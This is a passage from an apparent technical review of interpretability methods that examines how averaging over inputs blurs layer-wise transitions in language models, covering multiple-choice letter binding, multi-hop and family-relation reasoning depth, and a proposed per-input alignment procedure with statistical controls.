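Suppose a model can copy the chosen letter at both layer 18 and layer 23. If it has chosen a letter by layer 18, the answer locks in there; otherwise it locks in at layer 23. The average is then steepest at layer 18 on a dataset where the model chooses early for most questions, and at layer 23 where it mostly chooses late. The hard decision layer differs by five layers between the two datasets, even though each layer does the same thing in both. Llama's results on SuperGPQA would fit this, but so would noise. A histogram of the lock-in layer for each question could distinguish these explanations, because two copying layers would produce two peaks.

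Recalling facts seems less tied to particular layers than choosing letters. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied questions that require up to four facts in a row. If each fact depended on the one before and was recalled at its own layer, the intermediate answers should become readable before the final one. But on four-step questions in Llama3-8B, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, and the first intermediate answer at layer 5.6. The comparison was between different token positions, and readouts from such early layers are noisy, although the reversal remained when they filtered out doubtful readings. They conclude that a model recalls facts across many layers and positions at once, in which case no single layer would make the transition occur at the same depth for every input.

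### Choosing an option before choosing its letter

Even in Qwen, the jump at layer 25 marks only the layer where the letter appears. The model may have worked out the answer earlier, at another token position and in another format. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, trained probes on school science questions to predict which option Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B would choose. At the line break after the last option, the probes became accurate in the middle layers. At the tokens just before the answer, accuracy stayed low until later layers and then rose sharply.

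To find out what the early probes were detecting, the researchers reassigned the letters without changing the order of the options. At the line break, the probes no longer identified the correct letter but still identified the position of the correct option. Just before the answer, they identified the letter but not the position. The models therefore seem to select an option first and attach its letter later.

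Changing only the signal that the probes detect at the line break had a negligible effect on the answer, so the model may not use that signal. In another test, Wong and colleagues replaced the entire vectors at the line breaks after individual options. This restored at least 70% of the difference in the answer's logit in seven of the eight conditions, so these positions carry information that affects the answer.

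Gupta and colleagues found a different pair of stages at the answer position itself. In the first half of the network, all the permitted letters rise to the top of the tuned lens's ranking, and the model chooses among them later. They checked this without a lens by inserting the vector from a question about sentiment into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still produced a letter when they inserted the vector in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they inserted it in a late one. The hard decision layer can't capture the first stage, because the method compares the four letters only with each other.

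The logit lens may itself add a delay. In Olmo, layer 24 determines the letter, but the letter's score rises most at layers 26 and 29. When Wiegreffe and colleagues labelled the options Q, Z, R and X, the lens first gave higher scores to the absent letters A to D and switched to the correct label only at layer 29. Swapping vectors also did not change the answer decisively until that layer. The researchers suggest that layer 24 encodes the position of the chosen option and layer 29 its label. A similar extra step could explain why roman numerals delay some of Qwen's answers.

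A model can produce the answer letter at the same layer for every question even if the layer at which it identifies the right option varies widely. Suppose it identifies the option at layers 8 through 23, equally often at each, and always produces the letter at layer 25. The depths at which it finds the answer have an SD of 4.6 layers, but the curve for the letter is a perfect step. Qwen's curve is steepest at layer 25 for both everyday and graduate-level questions. This makes sense if the layer only supplies the letter, but would be surprising if it marked the end of the reasoning. To measure when the reasoning ends, a researcher would have to read out the chosen option at the line break and record the depth at which it appears for each question separately.

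## Family-relation puzzles and depth that changes with difficulty

Even if the model always supplies the answer letter at the same layer, it may work out the answer at different layers for different questions. Some of that variation might come from difficulty. If a ten-step problem takes more layers than a two-step problem, averaging them together smooths the curve, and plotting them separately should give sharper curves. Researchers disagree about whether language models use more layers for harder problems.

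### Questions that need two facts

The oldest evidence comes from two-hop questions, where the model has to recall one fact before it can look up the next. Biran and colleagues tested six models on questions such as the one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". To find out which entity a vector encodes, they inserted it into another prompt that leads the model to describe the entity in words, a method called Patchscopes. They recorded the first layer at which the description named the intermediate entity (John Lennon) or the final answer (Yoko Ono). Four of the models gave these averages:

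| Model | Layers | Intermediate entity, correct cases | Answer, correct cases | Intermediate entity, incorrect cases | Answer, incorrect cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 | 11.9 | 17.2 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 | 29.2 | 35.9 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 14.1 | 4.9 | 13.6 |

On average, the intermediate entity appeared first in every model. In four of the six, both entities appeared later when the model got the question wrong despite knowing each fact separately. This fits Biran and colleagues' suspicion that the first step sometimes finishes too late for the second.

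The average depths don't establish that the intermediate entity appears before the answer within a single question. In LLaMA 3 8B, the method found the intermediate entity in 46% of the correct cases and the answer in 74%, so the two averages may share as few as 20% of those cases. Even if both averages covered the same questions, a gap of 4.6 layers would allow many exceptions. If the two depths varied independently with an SD of 4 layers each, the answer would appear first in about a fifth of the questions. The same caution applies to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses the logit lens to place the transition between the two steps at layer 5 of its model.

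With more steps, the depth of the answer doesn't simply increase. Liu and colleagues found the usual order for two-hop questions in Llama3-8B, with the intermediate entity at layer 4.6 on average and the answer at layer 10.1. But the answer appeared at layer 4.6 for three-step questions, about as early as for four-step ones. (In GPT-J, the other model they tested, there was no steady trend.)

These early appearances may have little to do with how Llama3-8B arrives at its answer. Liu and colleagues found that corrupting activations at the last few tokens affected the answer much less than corrupting them at the question's subject. The first layer at which an answer is readable may therefore be a poor measure of how many layers the model needed.

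### Two studies that found no change with difficulty

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured depth without trying to read the answer. They skipped one layer at all tokens up to some point in the answer and measured how much later layers' updates changed at the tokens after it. Their depth score is the average layer number weighted by the size of this effect, so it rises when later layers matter more. Like the expected layer that Tenney and colleagues used for BERT, this average can fall on a layer where little happens.

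*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* computes the score for 20 questions at each difficulty level of MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and for 20 at each number of steps in MQuAKE, the set of multi-step questions that Liu and colleagues used. The score does not increase with difficulty on either set. This result comes from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, and the paper's NeurIPS version also studies OLMo 2.

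Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, compared three datasets: HellaSwag (sentence completion), GSM8K (school arithmetic) and AIME24 (competition mathematics). They defined a model's effective depth in three ways. For Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the results were:

| Definition of effective depth | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
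| Layer updates begin to reinforce the residual stream instead of opposing it | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| The logit lens's distance from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 40 | 40 | 42 |
| The lens's top five tokens overlap with the final five by more than 0.3 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that models do not use more layers for harder problems. However, the first measure moves by three layers here, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B it gives layers 16, 11 and 16. The second gives layers 20, 1 and 24 for a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable, especially the two that use the logit lens. This much noise could easily hide a real shift of a few layers.

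### Stories with a known number of steps

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) chose a task in which they could control the number of steps. Each problem is a short story about a family. For example, a story might say that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister called Elizabeth. The model has to combine these two relations to work out that Elizabeth is Michael's daughter. The stories require combining between two and ten relations and contain no distracting facts. The test set has 100 stories for each number of relations.

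Every story ends just before the missing word, and all 14 possible answers are single tokens. The model therefore cannot write out intermediate steps before it answers. At each layer, the researchers applied the logit lens to the last token of the story. They recorded whether the correct relation ranked first among all tokens, whether it ranked first among the 14 family words, and the total probability of those 14 words.

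The tested models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters. In every model, the lens begins to assign high probability to family words about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most of the smaller models, the curves for easy and hard stories start to rise at the same layer but reach different heights. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the curves for easier stories rise several layers earlier.

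One accuracy curve can seem to start rising earlier than another because it ends higher, even if correct answers typically appear at the same depth in both. Suppose that correct answers to easy and hard stories appear at the same mean depth, with an SD of 3 layers, but the model eventually solves 80% of the easy stories and only 20% of the hard ones. Accuracy on the easy stories reaches 5% when one-sixteenth of the eventual successes have appeared. Accuracy on the hard stories reaches 5% only when a quarter have appeared, about 2.6 layers later.

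This can't be the whole explanation if the scatter is similar in every model, because the smaller models' curves differ in height but start together. A better test would compare the layers at which each curve reaches half its own maximum, rather than half its final value, because some models lose correct answers near the last layer. Phi-4-Reasoning is right on up to 50% of the ten-relation stories at intermediate layers, but on only 10% at the last layer, where it often predicts a blank line. Curth and colleagues suspect that its later training taught it to expect a different format.

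Easy and hard stories share a starting layer in the smaller models, but this doesn't prove that they take equally long either. A model may turn its answer into a family word at one fixed layer, as Qwen seems to do with answer letters. Curth and colleagues chose the logit lens over the tuned lens to find when the answer could be read directly, so their curves show when the model has finished both the reasoning and this conversion.

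### Tracing one relation by patching

Activation patching provides evidence that doesn't require the answer to be readable. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", so that the model gave a different answer. They then ran the altered story again, replacing the vector at one token and one layer with the vector from the original run, and measured how much of the original answer came back:

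recovery = (lead after patching − lead in altered run) / (lead in original run − lead in altered run)

The lead is the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, and negative recovery counts as zero. If patching the changed word restores the original answer, the information is still at that word, and if patching the last token restores it, the information has already reached that token.

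This requires a separate run for every combination of token and layer, so the experiments used only about 30 stories per setting, at first all about brothers and sisters. In longer stories, information left the changed word at earlier layers in most models, especially when the word was in the middle of the story. On average, it also reached the last token at earlier layers. When the stories included more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier in longer stories, but it did not reach the last token earlier.

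Longer stories make some processing start earlier, but in the larger models the correct answer becomes readable later. A single number for depth would hide this because the earlier start and later finish can cancel out.

The recovery curves for each story length also average over the position of the changed relation, which can create a shift by itself. Suppose that information always leaves the first and last relations at layer 16 and the middle ones at layer 10. The average is then 16 for a story with two relations and 12 for a story with six, even though the timing at each position is the same. Ruling this out requires comparing the same position across story lengths, and Curth and colleagues also plot their results this way. They report that the earlier departure is most pronounced for the middle relations, so the changing mix of positions probably exaggerates the shift in the overall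 average.

### Training models on the puzzles

Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories. In one version they used LoRA to adjust only the attention parts of the model, and in the other they retrained all the weights. They replaced the names with labels such as "Person1" so that the models couldn't memorise individual families. Both versions solved new stories of the lengths they had trained on, but they used their layers differently:

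| | LoRA | All weights retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Depth at which answers become readable | About the same for all story lengths | Later for longer stories, especially in larger models |
| Layers spent moving information between tokens | More for longer stories | More for longer stories, and many more overall |
| Stories with 11 to 15 relations | Still solved | Accuracy drops |
| General language ability | Mostly kept | Lost |

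The shift in the fully retrained models is the clearest evidence in the study that answers to harder stories appear later. These models solve short and long stories about equally well within the trained range, so differences in height can't explain much of it.

Retraining all of GPT-2 Large made it much worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 15.6 to more than 1,000, but only to 15.7 with LoRA. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general model needs some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens in the early layers, which limits how many it can use for a hard story.

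Csordás and colleagues found something similar in arithmetic. Small models trained from scratch used more layers for later steps of a calculation, particularly when they were not also trained to predict the question. Fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B had only a marginal effect, limited to the last one or two tokens before the answer. Both studies therefore show that models can learn to use more layers for harder problems, and their findings differ mainly on whether ordinary pretraining teaches them to.

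### Why the results differ

Curth and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies missed the effect because they averaged over many tokens and defined difficulty loosely. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how tokens within one answer differ. In a solution written by GPT-OSS-120B, words such as "and" and "is" settled at shallow layers, while results after an equals sign settled at deep ones. The number 13, part of the answer, settled at a shallower layer when the model repeated it.

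Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, of which 90 are routine and settle at layer 20 whatever the problem. The other ten depend on the reasoning and settle at layer 24 for an easy problem and layer 30 for a hard one. Averaging over the answer reduces this shift from six layers to 0.6. If the model also writes twice as many tokens for the hard problem, and the extra 100 are all routine, the shift falls to 0.1. A threshold measure like those of Hu and colleagues may not move at all, because the routine tokens alone are enough to bring the average past the threshold.

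For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect over all tokens and prompts, not a plain average as Curth and colleagues describe. They did this because some late layers might matter only rarely. Using the largest effect avoids diluting these rare cases, but it can hide a change in how often late layers matter. If they matter at 2% of the tokens in easy answers and 20% in hard ones, the largest effect may be much the same in both. The method also measures effects only on later tokens, so it misses any extra computation at the token where the model produces the answer.

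They also tested individual questions by erasing the vector at one token after a given layer and checking whether the answer changed. In arithmetic problems, the tokens for later steps stopped affecting the answer at about the same depth as those for earlier steps. They examined only a few problems this way, but because this test does not pool prompts, neither diluted averages nor maxima over prompts can explain the result.

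Curth and colleagues' appendix also gives little support to the averaging explanation. They repeated some of the earlier measurements on the family stories, both at the last token only and averaged over all tokens in the prompt. If averaging hid the effect of difficulty, the effect should have been clearer at the last token. Instead, in the pretrained models, longer stories led to slightly larger updates in some layers when the researchers averaged over all tokens, but not at the last token. The choice of measure may therefore matter more than the averaging, though the stories' tokens differ from those of a long written answer.

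Differences between the models can't explain the whole disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B is one of the models in which the rise comes earlier for easier family stories, yet Csordás and colleagues found no increase in its depth score. Loose definitions of difficulty can't explain all of it either, since the earlier work includes MQuAKE, which specifies the number of steps. But the model has to recall facts to answer MQuAKE's questions, whereas the family stories supply every fact and the model only has to combine them.

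Results differ again for long tasks that involve tools. *Do Agents Think Deeper?* (2026) reports that models use more and deeper layers in later turns of these tasks. But later turns also have more text before them, so greater difficulty is not the only possible cause.

Chen and colleagues avoid averaging depths by measuring the share of tokens that settle only in the last 15% of layers. This share's correlation with accuracy averaged about 0.69 across 32 combinations of models and benchmarks, but each correlation used only five groups of answers, so the individual values are unreliable. If the share mainly measured difficulty, we would expect a negative correlation, since models get hard problems wrong more often. Longer answers to hard problems might contain so many routine words that the share falls even when the reasoning tokens settle later.

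### How much scatter sorting removes

Whichever account is right about difficulty, sorting inputs by a known variable is a simple way to reduce the scatter in an averaged curve. The variable could equally be a token's part of speech or its frequency. For any grouping,

total variance of depths = average variance within groups + variance of the group means

where larger groups count for proportionally more. Plotting each group separately removes the second term and leaves the first.

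Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of stories with two, six and ten relations, and that the answers appear on average at layers 18, 21 and 24, with an SD of 3 layers within each group. The variance within groups is 9, and the variance of the group means is (9 + 0 + 9) / 3 = 6, so the total variance is 15. Sorting the stories by number of relations therefore reduces the SD from about 3.9 layers across the dataset to 3 within each group.

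If every answer appears in a single step and the depths within each group are normally distributed, the mixed curve takes about 10 layers to rise from 10% to 90% of its height, and each sorted curve still takes about 7.7. The sorted curves show that the groups differ in depth, but they remain smooth. Each curve in the study by Curth and colleagues is also an average over 100 stories, so its slope doesn't show whether the answer to any one story appears suddenly.

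Sorting stories by their number of relations has an important advantage over aligning trials on their own signals because the researcher knows that number before measuring anything, so noise in the readout can't affect the grouping and create a false step. If the researcher recorded a depth for each story, then with 100 stories per group and an SD of 3 layers, the standard error of a group's mean depth would be 0.3 layers, and a shift of three layers would be easy to detect.

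The shift could still arise in different ways. All the hard stories might need three more layers, or half of them might need six more and the rest none. Stories with more relations also contain more text, so prompt length could be responsible. Adding irrelevant sentences to the short stories would separate the effect of prompt length from that of the number of relations.

The number of relations is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. In one of the five-relation stories, Jim is Kenneth's grandson, Adrian is Jim's brother and Juan is Adrian's brother. The last two relations don't change the answer, because all three are Kenneth's grandsons. Curth and colleagues note that adding a sibling usually leaves the answer unchanged, whereas adding a parent changes it. A story with five relations may therefore need fewer reasoning steps than one with four. Sorting stories by the number of relations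 that change the answer, as well as by the total, should remove more of the variance within each group.

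## Applying the timing corrections to layers

Sorting stories by difficulty does not remove the variation in transition depth within each group. To remove it, a researcher would have to estimate the transition depth of each input and align the inputs at that point, as neuroscientists do with trials. No published study appears to have done this in full for the layers of an ordinary transformer, or to have fitted a hidden Markov or switching model with the layer as its time axis. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, though researchers have already tried some of its parts.

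### The nearest existing work

In *The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout*, Lam-Muir (2026) aligned inputs one by one in a recurrent-depth model, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly. The model is tiny, with 30 million parameters and a four-layer block. It learned 2,000 invented facts about 200 entities and answered questions that required chaining up to ten of them.

For each of 274 questions, Lam-Muir found the first iteration (one pass through the block) at which the right answer ranked first, and compared that answer's lead over the highest-ranked alternative before and after that pass. The median lead ranged from −2.7 to −0.4 logits before the pass, depending on the length of the chain, and from 5.9 to 8.5 after it.

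As Lam-Muir points out, the change of sign follows from the alignment, because an answer ranks first exactly when its lead is positive. But the alignment does not account for the size of the jump, since an answer that trails by one logit needs to gain only slightly more than one to rank first, and these answers typically gained between six and ten.

Lam-Muir compared the jumps with 71 steps that started from a similar lead but did not reach first place. About 96% of the jumps were larger than nine-tenths of those steps. This comparison is partly circular, since a step that starts one logit behind and fails to reach first place cannot have risen by more than one logit. The overshoot is better evidence of an abrupt change, at least from one iteration to the next. Each iteration runs through four layers, so the lead could still have grown gradually within it.

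Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, came close to the idea of shared decoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, called latents, from a large learned set. Researchers usually train one for each layer, but Lawson and colleagues trained a single one on the vectors from all layers, so that the same latent could be active at different layers for different tokens. They then split the variance of the layer at which a latent is active into variance within single tokens and variance between tokens.

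For a given token, a latent was often active at just one layer, and that layer differed from token to token. Over 10 million tokens, the variance within a token was only about 1–10% of the total. The researchers had expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on.

The large variance between tokens does not by itself show that a lasting computation starts at different depths, because latents that fire rarely and at random would give much the same result. The autoencoder for Pythia-70m, for example, has 32,768 latents and allows 32 to be active at a time, so the average latent is active in about 0.1% of vectors. If it fired at random at that rate in each of the model's six layers, more than 99% of the tokens that activated it would do so at only one layer, and the variance within a token would be well under 1% of the total. The real latents persist across layers more than this random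 firing would predict.

Other studies use suitable methods but apply them to different problems. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) and *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fit switching models in which a hidden state governs how the activations change, but their time axis is the steps in the model's written reasoning, not its layers. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (2024) applies dynamic time warping to layers to match one model's layers with another's. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) looks for the text layer that best matches each speech layer within a model. None of these studies accounts for the possibility that two inputs of the same kind pass through the same stages at different layers.

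### From single-input scores to an aligned curve

The procedure has four steps, with a fifth as an alternative to the third and fourth:

1. Obtain a graded score for every held-out input at every layer, such as the correct answer's lead in logits, or the raw output of a probe that did not train on that input. Do this with two readouts that share as little noise as possible.
2. Test whether the transition depth varies between inputs.
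3. Estimate each input's transition depth from the first readout.
4. Shift the inputs so that their estimated depths coincide, and average the second readout.
5. Alternatively, fit K shared decoders, let each input switch between them at its own layers, and allow switches only to the next stage.

For step 2, the two readouts make the variance test more reliable because we can use the covariance of their scores across inputs at each layer. Noise that affects only one readout drops out on average. If the depth of the transition varies across inputs, the covariance should peak in the middle of the rise, as the variance does. Some inputs may score higher than others at every layer, but that also raises the covariance before and after the rise. If there is no peak, there is no reason to align anything.

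For step 3, a simple method is to fit a step to each input. Let a be the typical score before the rise and a + b the typical score after it. For each candidate layer t, compute

error(t) = sum over layers before t of (score − a)² + sum over layers from t on of (score − a − b)²

and choose the t with the smallest error. Because every layer contributes, one chance reading matters less than it does for the first-hit or lock-in layer. Inputs that never reach the upper level have no transition to align, so the researcher should leave them out and report how many there were.

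Rank-based rules can fail because of a single token. Gupta and colleagues defined the transition to choosing between options as the first layer at which the permitted answers fill all the top ranks. This rule agreed with their swapping experiments in GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B, but not in Llama3-8B. In that model, "neutral" was among the top tokens on a sentiment task that allowed only "positive" and "negative", and one of the letters on MMLU sometimes appeared in lower case. The rule therefore placed the transition too late.

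*Think Shallow, Solve Deep* (2026) uses the lock-in layer for models that repeat a block and calls it a retrospective diagnostic. It can therefore be used to align inputs after a complete run, but not to decide when to stop a running model.

The following example, with invented scores, applies steps 3 and 4 to six inputs in a ten-layer model. The second column gives the depth estimated from the first readout, and the others give the scores from the second:

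| Input | Estimated depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| B | 4 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| C | 5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 6 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
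| E | 8 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| F | 8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Average | | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average climbs from layer 3 to layer 8 and never gains more than 0.20 in one layer. Counting layers from each input's estimated depth gives a very different curve:

| Layers from estimated depth | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
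|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.92 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The largest gain is now 0.68. It would have been 0.83 if input E's jump had been estimated from the first readout at layer 7, where it occurs. Because the readouts are separate, an error in the estimated depth blurs the step. The same noise could have helped to create the step if a single readout had been used. If all six inputs had followed the averaged curve, no set of shifts could have produced a gain above 0.20 (apart from noise in the second readout), because averaging shifted copies of a curve never produces a steeper one.

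The aligned table stops at two layers on either side of the estimated depth because some inputs have no scores further out. For input A, three layers before its estimated depth would be before the first layer, and for E and F, three layers after would be past the last. The missing inputs are always those with the smallest or largest estimated depths, so an aligned curve can bend at its ends just because the set of inputs being averaged changes.

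Fitting shared decoders is more ambitious. It can find several stages and does not require a score that rises from one level to another. The forward-only rule keeps it from fitting too much noise. In a 32-layer model, an input can pass through three stages in order in only 465 ways, because the two switches must fall at two of the 31 boundaries between layers. Without the rule, any of the three decoders could apply at each layer, and there would be nearly two quadrillion sequences.

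The forward-only rule may be wrong for some inputs. GPT-2 reaches and then loses the right next token in many cases, and *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar for division in Llama 3.2 3B. In more than 10% of cases, a probe could read the correct result after layer 4 but not after layer 5. With a forward-only model, such an input is either assigned a late switch or fitted poorly. A researcher could therefore also fit a model without the rule and compare the two on new inputs. The timings for those inputs must come from something other than the answer the decoders are supposed to recover. The comparison by Vidaurre and colleagues was flawed because its timings relied on that answer.

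### Few layers and changing coordinates

A brain recording has hundreds of time points, but most models have only tens of layers. Five stages in a 32-layer model would last about six layers each, and a change that takes two layers is hard to distinguish from one that takes a single layer. Reading the residual stream after the attention part as well as after the feed-forward part of each layer doubles the number of points, but it adds less than twice the information because neighbouring readings share most of their content.

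Repeating a trial also can't average out noise here, because the same input gives the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Rewording the question does change the activations, so two versions of a question could supply the two readouts the procedure needs, if the wording has little effect on the transition depth. If the wording does shift the depth, the aligned curve becomes flatter, which is a cautious error because it understates how sharp the transition is.

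Changes in coordinates between layers are a more serious problem. An electrode stays in place throughout a trial, but the direction that carries a piece of information in the residual stream can change from layer to layer. A shared decoder could therefore fail at layer 20 even though the information is still present for every input, and the fit would probably treat this failure as the start of a new stage. Because the layer's weights are the same for every input, the false stage would tend to start at the same layer for all of them, making the transition depths look less scattered than they are.

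How well a probe transfers between layers depends on what it decodes. Štefánik and colleagues trained probes to recover which number from 0 to 999 a token represents. Their probe uses sine waves because language models encode numbers in wave-like patterns. In Llama 3.2 1B, they trained a probe at each layer and tested it on all the others. The probes worked very well on both near and distant layers, except the first and last. When the researchers trained a probe on all layers but one and tested it on the one left out, accuracy was close to 100% at the intermediate layers of six models. Single-layer probes transferred least well in OLMo 2 1B.

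These results make a shared decoder look feasible, but the probes tracked the value of a number token, which is present from the start and persists across layers. The timing corrections are meant for information that the model computes in later layers. If a result first appears at layer 12 for one input and layer 20 for another, it may not have the same direction at both layers.

Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026), in *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, found much worse transfer. In Greek, a relative clause such as "that the student likes" can place the verb before or after its subject without changing the meaning. The researchers tried to tell the two orders apart in an 8-billion-parameter Greek version of Llama, using King and Dehaene's method of training at one point and testing at another. They summarised each of 128 sentences at each layer by the mean, variance,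 skewness and kurtosis of its activations.

Probes from layers 5 to 19 generally worked on each other's layers. But a probe trained on layers 20 to 31 did worse than chance on a run of earlier layers, classifying 99.3% of sentences with the less usual order as having the usual one. Zacharopoulos and colleagues interpret this as a directional recoding towards the usual order, and note that the probe's coefficients change sign around layer 22.

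The 99.3% is less striking because the probe also classified 98.0% of the usual sentences as usual, so it gave almost every sentence the same label. A change in scale could cause that. Activation vectors generally grow longer with depth, so a threshold that separates the two orders in late layers may have all the early activations on one side, unless the normalisation corrects for the change in scale.

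The area under the ROC curve depends only on how the probe ranks the sentences, so a shift that affects them all equally can't explain why it also fell below 0.5. A difference in timing could explain it, as in the face-recognition data of Li and colleagues, if the model takes a layer or so longer to process the less usual order. Testing this would require estimating each sentence's transition depth, aligning the sentences by that depth, and repeating the transfer test.

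One remedy for changing coordinates is to convert every layer's vectors to the last layer's coordinates first. *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites a finding by Razzhigaev and colleagues that a linear map can turn one layer's vectors into the next layer's almost perfectly, so a chain of such maps could do the conversion. But a map that reproduces 99% of the variance may still lose the information of interest if that information lies in the remaining 1%. A map fitted to the inputs under study may also absorb a change that they all undergo at that layer, so fitting the maps to unrelated text is safer.

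Lawson and colleagues used tuned lenses to do this. The translation increased the share of a latent's variance that lay within single tokens, but latents still tended to be active at different layers for different tokens. The changing format therefore explained only part of their result, at least as far as a tuned lens corrects for it.

The length of the vectors needs its own correction. Lam-Muir first concluded that the model's internal state moves unusually little around the moment the answer appears, but withdrew the claim after the pattern reversed with measures that took vector length into account. Lawson and colleagues subtract each layer's average vector before they compare directions.

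Before fitting shared decoders, a researcher can check whether the coordinates are stable across layers. The check uses only inputs whose transition came early, say before layer 12. The researcher trains a probe on some of these inputs at layer 15 and tests it on the others at layer 25. All of them have made the transition by layer 15, so if the probe fails, differences in transition depth can't be the reason.

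### Controls for a false step

Even with two readouts, an aligned step needs comparison with what the same procedure produces when there is no step:

| Control | How to run it | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | Apply the whole procedure to scores with realistic noise and no transition | Alignment created the step |
| Shared ramp | Simulate inputs that all follow the averaged curve, with matched noise | Readout noise makes one common ramp look like scattered steps |
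| Shuffled labels | Assign the answers to the wrong inputs, retrain the probes and estimate the depths again | The method can fit any set of answers |
| Separate data | Estimate depths from one readout and average another | The same noise set the depth and raised the score |

The noise control matters for any rule that always selects some layers. *When Shallow Wins* (2026) looks for "reasoning-hop" layers by measuring how much the average length of the activation vectors changes from each layer to the next. It marks the layers where the change reaches the 75th percentile. This rule selects about a quarter of the layers in any model, such as about eight in a 32-layer model, and would select as many if the changes were random numbers.

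Noise for this control should resemble the real readout. Scores at neighbouring layers rise and fall together, so independent random values would misestimate the false step. One option is to score a randomly chosen wrong answer for each input and apply the same procedure. This preserves the model's activations and the correlations between layers, although a plausible wrong answer may go through its own transition.

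*Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers* (2026) includes a related control. The paper divides three models into phases according to how similar neighbouring layers are, with boundaries at a quarter and three-quarters of the depth. With random embeddings, the phases disappeared and the similarity stayed above 0.92 throughout, so the phases are not a general property of high-dimensional vectors. The control can't show whether single inputs change phase at those boundaries, because the boundaries are defined to be the same for every input.

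The simulated ramp is the most important control for testing whether inputs change in steps, because noise can produce a lot of scatter in the estimated depths. In the earlier 32-layer example, the averaged curve gains about 0.1 per layer at its steepest. If every input followed that curve, but the readout scored one of them 0.3 too high at every layer, that input would cross the halfway point about three layers early. Such errors, with an SD of 0.3, would therefore scatter the estimated depths by about three layers even though all the inputs change in the same way.

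To match the noise, the researcher should measure it at layers before and after the rise. During the rise, any real differences in depth between inputs add to the variance, and a simulation that counted this as noise would produce an aligned curve that is too steep for a fair comparison. If the real inputs still give a steeper aligned curve than the simulated ones, a common ramp with that much noise is an unlikely explanation.

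Shuffling labels is most useful with shared decoders, which can fit the data in many more ways than a single shift per input can. As with TUDA, the baseline is fair only if the researcher also re-estimates the timings after shuffling.

Using separate data is hard with layers because two probes trained on different inputs still read the same activations, so a chance fluctuation in an input can affect both. Lam-Muir acknowledges this kind of dependence between the answer's rank and the movement of the internal state, which come from the same vectors. Using two wordings of a question, or two token positions that should carry the same information, gives a cleaner separation.

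Models also allow a check that is almost impossible in a brain, because the researcher can create transitions at known depths. The researcher adds the direction that the probe reads to the residual stream at layer 10 in some inputs, layer 14 in others and layer 18 in the rest. If the procedure can't recover these depths and the sharp step, it can't be trusted with natural transitions. Recovering them is only a minimum requirement, because an artificial transition is probably easier to detect.

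### What to report beside the averaged curve

Most papers could report more about single inputs without any alignment, because they already compute a score for each input before averaging. The most useful addition is a histogram of transition depths, with the rule that defines them and the share of inputs that never make the transition. For right-or-wrong readouts, the histogram should show the first-hit and lock-in layers separately.

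This would help with claims such as those in *The Ignition Index* (2026), which fits S-shaped curves to probe accuracy and treats their steepness as a sign of abrupt "ignition". The paper reports much steeper curves across iterations than across layers in Huginn, a model that repeats a block of layers. Individual inputs may change more abruptly across iterations, or the point at which they change may just vary less from input to input. Two histograms, one of the iterations and one of the layers at which individual inputs change, could help separate these explanations.

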